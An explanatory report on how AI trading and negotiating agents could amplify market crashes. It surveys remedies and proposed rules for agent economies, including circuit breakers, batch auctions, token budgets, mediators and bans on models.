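Kohli then modelled how agents would have affected real crises. The danger is greatest in fast crashes. When these shares fell 39.7% in early 2020, agents with a tenth of the market would have deepened the fall by another 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, they would have slightly raised the lowest point, because they would have sold early and bought some shares back before the bottom.

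### Different models, same sales

Kohli tested several remedies, each against an identical market without it. These are the changes in the index falls that agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers instead of one dominant one | no clear change |
| Much more personal advice | +6% |
| Large random errors added to each agent's forecasts | +12% |
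| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A breaker on agents' total trading | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three measures together | −63% |

Using more model providers to make agents less correlated had no effect here. Agents' opinions mostly move money from one share to another, but the whole market falls when agents cut their holdings of every share at once. Their risk rules make them do this, and two agents with the same rule sell on the same day even if they use different models.

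Using different models did help when one was faulty, the case Breeden described. Kohli fed false bad news to one provider's agents for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of all agents, compared with 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also treats a shared model as a danger in itself, which adding more agents on that model cannot reduce. It favours separate models, hard limits on agents' total orders and a kill switch for synchronised action. The two works agree once faulty models and ordinary selling are considered separately, since using different models limits how many agents a fault affects, while ordinary selling is limited by varying the agents' risk settings.

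The most effective change also depended on the rule. When all agents used volatility targets, varying the settings reduced the falls by 65% and slower trading reduced them by 19%. When all agents used loss rules, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Loss rules already act at different times because clients hold different portfolios, but each rule sells half a portfolio at once.

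When agents together try to trade at least 20% of a normal day's volume, Kohli's breaker caps their combined trading at 10%. If they want to sell 25% of a day's volume, for example, 10% goes through that day and the rest waits. On its own, this breaker was active on 14.6% of days. A version with both limits halved reduced the falls by 59% but was active on more than half of all days, which makes it a permanent restriction on agents. Combined with slower trading and varied settings, the original breaker was active on only 0.7% of days, or about two trading days a year.

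Together, the three measures reduced the falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, without a measurable cost to clients. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, though Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real models. No trader in the simulation anticipates the agents' sales. In a real market, a hedge fund that knew agents would be selling for five days could sell first and buy back more cheaply at the end, which would reduce the benefit of slower trading.

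The model's shortest time step is a day, so the model doesn't show whether a breaker could act fast enough in a crash that takes minutes.

### What should trip the stop

Unlike a price halt, which triggers after selling has pushed prices down, a stop for AI agents can trigger on the selling itself. The American market-wide halt triggers only after a 7% fall in one day, so agents that push the index down by 1.41% in a week would not set it off. They would set off a circuit breaker that counts their orders, perhaps before prices had moved very far.

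However, agents that all sell at once may be right to do so. When the fund in the ECB study is certain to fail, every investor should leave it. A breaker would treat this case like a needless run, because the orders look the same. If it restricted only AI agents, people who trade for themselves could get out while the agents' clients waited. Clients would then have a reason to avoid agents, or to choose ones that sell earlier. Kohli's agents don't respond to the breaker in this way, so the simulation can't show whether the breaker would have a magnet effect of its own.

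Counting agents' orders also requires knowing which orders come from agents. EU exchanges already receive labels that identify the algorithm behind an order, but the labels don't have to name the AI model the algorithm runs on. According to Business Quarter, financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If a cap applied only to "AI agents", firms would also have a reason to call their programs something else.

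Firms don't want to share their clients' trades, but Kohli's breaker needs only the total. Each firm would add up its own clients' trades, and an encrypted calculation would combine the sums and add a little random noise to hide any single client's trades. With ten million clients, the noise made no difference to the breaker. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it caused false alarms on about 23 extra days in every hundred.

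### Who would hold the switch

The existing tools and Kohli's breaker differ in who controls them and how trading returns to normal:

| | Price halt | A firm's kill switch | Breaker on agents' trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The price reaches a published limit | One firm's program misbehaves | Agents' combined orders reach a limit |
| Who holds it | Exchanges, usually through an automatic rule | The firm, its broker or an exchange | A supervisor or a body that firms share |
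| What it stops | All trading in a share or the market | That firm's orders | Agents' trades above the cap |
| How trading resumes | After a set time, with an auction | When the firm has dealt with the fault | Agents keep trading under the cap |

A stop for a faulty model that many firms use would not fit any of these columns. The company that runs the model might notice strange answers across all its customers, but it doesn't see their orders. An exchange sees the orders but not the reasons for them. Each trading firm sees both, but only for itself. Somebody would have to combine this information within minutes and have the power to act on it in every market where the agents trade. The Bank of England could not stop agents in New York, and a stop in London alone might move the selling to New York, much as orders for Accenture moved to other exchanges in 2010.

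The holder of a kill switch would also need to be careful about what it stops. Suppose an AI agent places Firm A's orders in the earlier example. A switch that cancels all agents' orders would remove A's bid at $9.99, and the next seller would get only $9.90 a share. If most liquidity providers are agents, cancelling their orders could cause the crash the switch was meant to stop.

A narrower rule could leave agents' standing offers in place and only prevent them from selling to other people's bids. That would keep A's bid in the market for a while, but A wants to resell what it buys and may withdraw the bid if it fears being stuck with the shares. This loss of liquidity doesn't appear in Kohli's results, because a formula supplies the liquidity there and no stop can remove it.

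### Letting the agents back in

Price halts end on a timer because they are meant to give traders time to send orders for an auction. A timer makes less sense when a model is faulty, since the fault will still be there 15 minutes later. Someone has to find the cause, which might be a bad update or a false news feed. Firms can then return to an earlier version or use a different model, and test it in a copy of the market before it trades.

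While the agents are stopped, the people and firms they trade for still own their shares. A pensioner who needs cash must be able to sell without her agent, and a trading firm needs a simple program to manage the risks it already holds. If all firms switch to the same substitute model, they will again depend on one provider.

Human oversight also remains practical here. A person can't approve thousands of trades, but she can decide whether an agent is fit to return, as the designated employee must when a European firm's algorithm has switched itself off. If a fault affected hundreds of firms, a regulator would have to decide which ones returned first. If every agent came back in the same minute with a day's worth of delayed sales, prices could fall again, so the agents would need to return in groups or with low trading limits at first.

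## Proposed trading rules for economies of AI agents

An emergency stop acts only after agents have begun to cause trouble. Other proposals would set rules before most trading starts. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to form their own economic layer, where they hire, pay and bargain with each other faster than people can follow.

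Such an economy can arise unplanned, as people and firms adopt agents one by one, or someone can build it for a purpose. It can also be more or less permeable, which means that events inside it affect the human economy and the other way round:

| | Permeable | Largely sealed off |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned | Agents shop and trade with ordinary money | Agents deal mostly with each other because dealing with people is awkward |
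| Planned | A city lets agents run its delivery vehicles under supervision | Researchers run a test market with play money |

Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading for an unplanned agent economy so closely connected to the human one that a flash crash among agents could spread to everyone else. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, would make that harder. But a fully sealed market would be useless, since an agent that books a hotel room has to pay the hotel. No single firm or government decides how open the whole agent economy is to the human one.

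### High-frequency negotiation

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to engage in "high-frequency negotiation", the counterpart of high-frequency trading, because people will want their agents to bargain faster and more often to get the best deal. Some of this would be useful, since agents could make deals that few people would bother to arrange themselves. For example, if two agents want the same holiday flat for the same week, the first could pay the second to look elsewhere, and the second could spend the money on something its principal wants more.

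More bargaining can also be wasteful. Suppose a used car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, so a sale at any price in between gives them $2,000 to share. An agent that spends an extra $100 on computing moves the price by $300 in its principal's favour, unless the other agent does the same. Each side is $200 better off by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend. The price doesn't change, and together they lose $200. But if the extra bargaining reveals that the buyer has no use for the winter tyres, which the owner can sell elsewhere for $300, they gain more than the $200 they spent.

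In a later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers propose tiny taxes on agents' interactions to discourage brute-force bargaining and constant querying, though they warn that such taxes have risks. In the car example, a tax of just over $200 per agent would end the haggling over the price, but also the search that finds the tyres.

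They also argue that markets should not simply reward whoever finishes a task first, because safety checks take time. An agent that spends two seconds checking for fraud loses to one that skips the check. They propose a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more. A batch auction with a ten-second interval would remove the penalty for the delay more directly, though careful agents would still have to pay for the computing.

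### Equal budgets for computing time

People with better agents would probably get better deals, and their advantage would add up over frequent negotiations. Tomašev and colleagues propose to counter this with an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or data.

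Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a computer with 10 free hours during the day and 40 at night. Each has 100 tokens. Ana needs her results by this evening, while Ben and Cleo can wait until morning. The auction finds prices at which the agents want exactly the hours available:

| | Hours bought | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 day hours | 10 tokens |
| Ben | 20 night hours | 5 tokens |
| Cleo | 20 night hours | 5 tokens |

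The result passes Dworkin's envy test, because nobody would prefer another person's hours to their own. All three also do better than they would under an equal split of every hour, which would give Ana only 3⅓ hours before her deadline and the others 16⅔ hours each. An agent gains nothing by bidding early, as long as all bids arrive before the auction closes.

Equal tokens don't guarantee equal results. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more done in an hour, and that people without agents would be left out. Ben could also register a second agent under a false name and collect another 100 tokens. The price of a night hour would then rise to 7.5 tokens, and Ben would get about 27 hours and Cleo about 13. The proposed defence is proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different human being, for example through an iris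 scan or vouching by people the system already trusts.

### What a matching rule can guarantee

The auction for computing time relies on its rules rather than on considerate bidders. Omar Inverso, Emilio Tuosto and Dragiša Žunić make this case more generally in *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment*, presented at a workshop in July 2026. They argue that alignment in the usual sense, getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend, isn't enough in a market whose matching rules reward harmful behaviour, and that the rules need aligning too.

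They propose to write the rules in a precise mathematical form in which orders behave like chemicals. A compatible buy and sell order react to produce a trade, a better-priced order blocks a worse one, and whatever is left over stays for the next step. Researchers can then separate what the rules guarantee from what depends on the traders:

| Provable from the rules | Dependent on behaviour |
|---|---|
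| No bid is left standing above an offer to sell | Sniping and latency races |
| Trades respect the order of priority | Deliberate delay and manipulation |
| Unfilled orders remain available | Spreads, liquidity and stability |

The rules of a continuous order book create an incentive for latency races, because a stale offer goes to whoever's message arrives first. But the rules alone don't prove that anyone will build a microwave tower to be faster, since that depends on what the tower costs and what its owner hopes to earn.

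A rule can still provably remove one cause of the race. In Budish's batch auction, swapping the arrival times of two new orders within an interval never changes who trades or at what price, whereas in a continuous order book it often does. But traders may pay for speed if it helps them get an order in just before the interval closes. *Transaction Ordering Auctions* (2023) finds that on a blockchain, fast bidders can bid less near the end of a batch, since slower rivals may miss the close. In its model, bidders spend all their profits on speed before the bidding begins, although the race is much less severe than under first come, first served.

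Some trading rules come with a proof that traders can't gain by misstating what an item is worth to them. The proof assumes rational traders, but learning agents may not behave as it assumes. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction, bidding programs settled on prices far below what theory predicted.

Formal proofs have an advantage over simulations, which test only some of the possible sequences of orders. According to Inverso and colleagues, software called Imandra already lets people reason formally about the matching rules of exchanges and dark pools. Their paper is a position paper and reports no tests.

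### Changing the choice of agent

*Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) argues for mediation in the design of AI agents. Before agents meet, the people they act for choose a model, instructions and tools, and the best choice depends on what the other side chooses. A mediator is anyone who can change this game, such as a platform or a regulator.

In their main example, two firms use agents to negotiate a contract. Each chooses a strong or a cheap model, and Firm 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power to Firm 2. These are some of the payoffs:

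| Choices | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both strong, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Left alone, the firms end up in the top row, because a cheap model is better for Firm 1 whatever Firm 2 does, and a cheap model with the tool is better for Firm 2 whatever Firm 1 does. Both would prefer the middle row. If a platform bans the tool, they move to the bottom row. The total rises by 0.67, but Firm 2 loses 0.05, so it has a reason to oppose the ban.

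A mediator can also use payments, recommendations or information. In the earlier example, two trading firms would both be better off if neither bought a fast connection, but buying one raised a firm's yearly profit by $2 million whatever its rival did. An extra charge of more than $2 million for the connection would keep both firms slow, so neither would pay it. With three firms, the charge would have to exceed about $3.7 million, because a firm that buys speed gives up a smaller share of the rents. An exchange that makes its money by selling speed would rather charge the two firms slightly less than $2 million and collect it from both.

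Merely recommending that both firms stay slow would fail, because each would still gain by ignoring the advice. Recommendations work when the parties mainly need to coordinate. Madmon and Tennenholtz give the example of two firms whose agents must use the same message format but whose owners prefer different ones. If a mediator picks one of the formats by coin toss and recommends it to both firms, neither gains by deviating.

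### Mediators and bans put to the test

These examples are calculations, but researchers have tried related mechanisms with language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player gains by defecting. In the simplest game, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

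The mediator here was a program that could play on an agent's behalf, following a published plan. One such plan is to cooperate if both players have handed over their decision and to defect otherwise. Handing over is then worth 2 points if the other player does so too, while refusing is worth at most 1. The researchers also tried contracts, in which players promise each other payments that depend on what they do. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. On a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates, the average payoffs were:

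| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Seeing a stranger's past behaviour | 23% to 32% |
| Playing the same partner repeatedly | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Payoffs under mediators and contracts rose to almost 100% when the researchers simulated users switching to the models that earned most. This is encouraging because competition usually undermines cooperation. But the models knew all the payoffs, and firms that choose agents usually don't. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) notes that a firm can't normally see which model the other side uses, or what it would have earned by using a different model.

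A mediator of this kind could solve part of the speed race. If it kept both firms slow when both had signed up, and bought speed for a firm that had signed up alone, each would earn $5 million instead of $2 million. It could not keep out a third firm, which would make a small profit even if all three were fast. Sellers could also use such mediators and contracts to keep prices high, so a regulator would need to know what the agents were cooperating on.

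Bans are more open to doubt. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, used records of 80,100 games in which 13 models bargained, negotiated or tried to persuade each other. They used these records to calculate which models two people would choose under different market rules, and which rules a regulator would prefer.

In one case, a regulator who wants fairness sets rules that give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Then a new model comes out that Alice would use under those rules, which would make the outcome less fair. The regulator switches to rules under which neither of them uses the new model, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. The researchers call this the Poisoned Apple effect. In bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, it accounted for 25.0% of the cases in which a release helped one side and harmed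 the other. The figure rose to 40.6% when the regulator could also ban one model.

The ban in Madmon and Tennenholtz's example works because the list of models never changes. Shapira and colleagues studied a changing list and found that after 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's existing rules were no longer the best ones. They calculated these figures rather than observing a real regulator, but the result suggests that rules for agents need frequent review.

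The proposals have reached very different stages:

| Proposal | How far anyone has tried it with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Batch clearing | In simulations |
| Mediators and contracts | In small games between language models |
| Bans on models | In calculations from recorded games |
| Equal budgets for shared resources | On paper, with a call for supervised pilots |
| Taxes on agents' interactions | On paper, though some blockchains charge bots higher fees |
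| Formal proofs about market rules | On paper, though software exists for checking exchanges |

### Where the spending goes next

If a batch auction stops agents from winning by arriving early, they may spend money on computing power, data or larger numbers of agents instead of fast connections. Blockchain bots similarly changed what they spent money on each time the rules changed.

In a fighting game that Kang and colleagues used alongside their trading simulation, a character can act only about five times a second, so answering in much less than 200 milliseconds brings no benefit. The best player they tested took 195 milliseconds, while a smaller model took 142 and did much worse. The designer of an agent for such a game does best to use the available time for better decisions.

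Spending on other advantages can be as wasteful as spending on speed. *Libra* (2019), a paper on fair matching in exchanges, warns that traders in a batch auction may order more than they want. Suppose Firm A is selling 100 shares, Firms B and C bid the same price for them, and the exchange divides the shares in proportion to order size. If B and C both order 100, each gets 50. If B orders 300 and C still orders 100, B gets 75, so C has a reason to order more as well. The exchange could give every bidder an equal share instead, but then B could get 75 by bidding through three agents.

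Hirshleifer's distinction between discovery and foreknowledge helps to sort useful spending from waste:

| Spending on | Useful if it | Mostly wasted if it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | finds a better match or avoids a mistake | only shifts the price of a deal that would have happened anyway |
| Data | reveals damp in a flat before someone rents it | shows one trader a statistic shortly before its publication |
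| More agents | examines more options or serves more people | collects extra shares, tokens or lottery tickets |

Early access to a statistic can do some good. Hirshleifer points out that someone who has traded on secret knowledge has a strong incentive to publish it, so that prices move in his favour. Other people may then hear the news in time to use it.

Waste also depends on whether the rule leaves a profit to compete for. When B and C bid for A's stale offer in a batch auction, they push the price up until almost none of the original $9 is left, so neither has much reason to buy computing power instead of speed. A lottery removes the advantage of speed but leaves the profit in place. Suppose a concert hall uses a lottery to sell 100 tickets for $50 each that people could resell for $200, a total profit of $15,000. If each entry costs one cent, agents could find it worthwhile to keep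 entering until there are about 1.5 million entries. An auction would prevent this by raising the price, but fans with little money would lose their chance of a cheap ticket.

### Deals outside the venue

All these rules bind only people who trade where the rules apply, and share traders can already choose where to trade. According to Aldridge, Europe's recent shift away from continuous trading favoured both auctions and systematic internalisers, which are firms that fill clients' orders themselves instead of sending them to an exchange.

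AI agents could leave even more easily, because common communication standards let them find each other and bargain directly. If a restaurant platform holds every offer for ten seconds, Rosa's agent could message the customer's agent privately with a price valid for one second. An impatient agent would accept, and the platform's rule would have no effect.

In many cases, though, whoever makes the offer can set the rule without a regulator's help. The owner of a flat can announce that she will open all bids on Friday at noon. Firm A can post its offers only in a batch auction, so that B can't snipe them elsewhere. This works as long as the owner keeps to her deadline even when someone makes a high bid on Wednesday, and A still finds enough customers in the auction.

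Voluntary rules are much weaker when the harm falls on other people. Two agents that flood a shared service with messages, or sell shares to each other during a trading halt, may both be better off outside the venue. Three groups might be able to reach them there:

- Platforms can withhold something that agents need, such as payment services or a record of good conduct. They can't do much about agents that get these elsewhere.
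- The companies that supply agents could program them to wait for a deadline. A company that did this alone would lose customers if rival agents got better deals by acting sooner.
- Legislators could make it illegal to deal with an unregistered agent, a possibility that Tomašev and colleagues raise. *Distributional AGI Safety* would tie each agent's registration to the verified identity of its owner.

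Only a law would cover every private deal that agents make within a country. It would be hard to enforce, since two agents can agree on a price without leaving any public record. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that decentralised systems often have nobody who could impose or collect a mediator's payments.

Most deals eventually lead to a payment or a delivery, and a bank could refuse to pay an unregistered agent. But a bank that sees only the payment can't tell whether the agent won the deal by making a better offer or by being a tenth of a second faster.
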